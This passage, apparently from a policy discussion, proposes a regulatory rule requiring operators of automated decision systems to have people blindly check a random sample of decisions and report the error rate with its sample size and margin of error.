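A rule could avoid much of this by specifying the kind of evidence required but not the numbers. It could require an operator to have people check a random sample of decisions without seeing the system's answers, and to report the error rate with the sample size and margin of error. The operator would choose how many cases to check and when to raise an alarm. A small hospital could comply by reporting a wide margin, and the regulator would see how uncertain the estimate was. The rule would need an exception for decisions whose correctness nobody can establish, such as a lender's refusals. None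 of the texts in the table contains such a rule.
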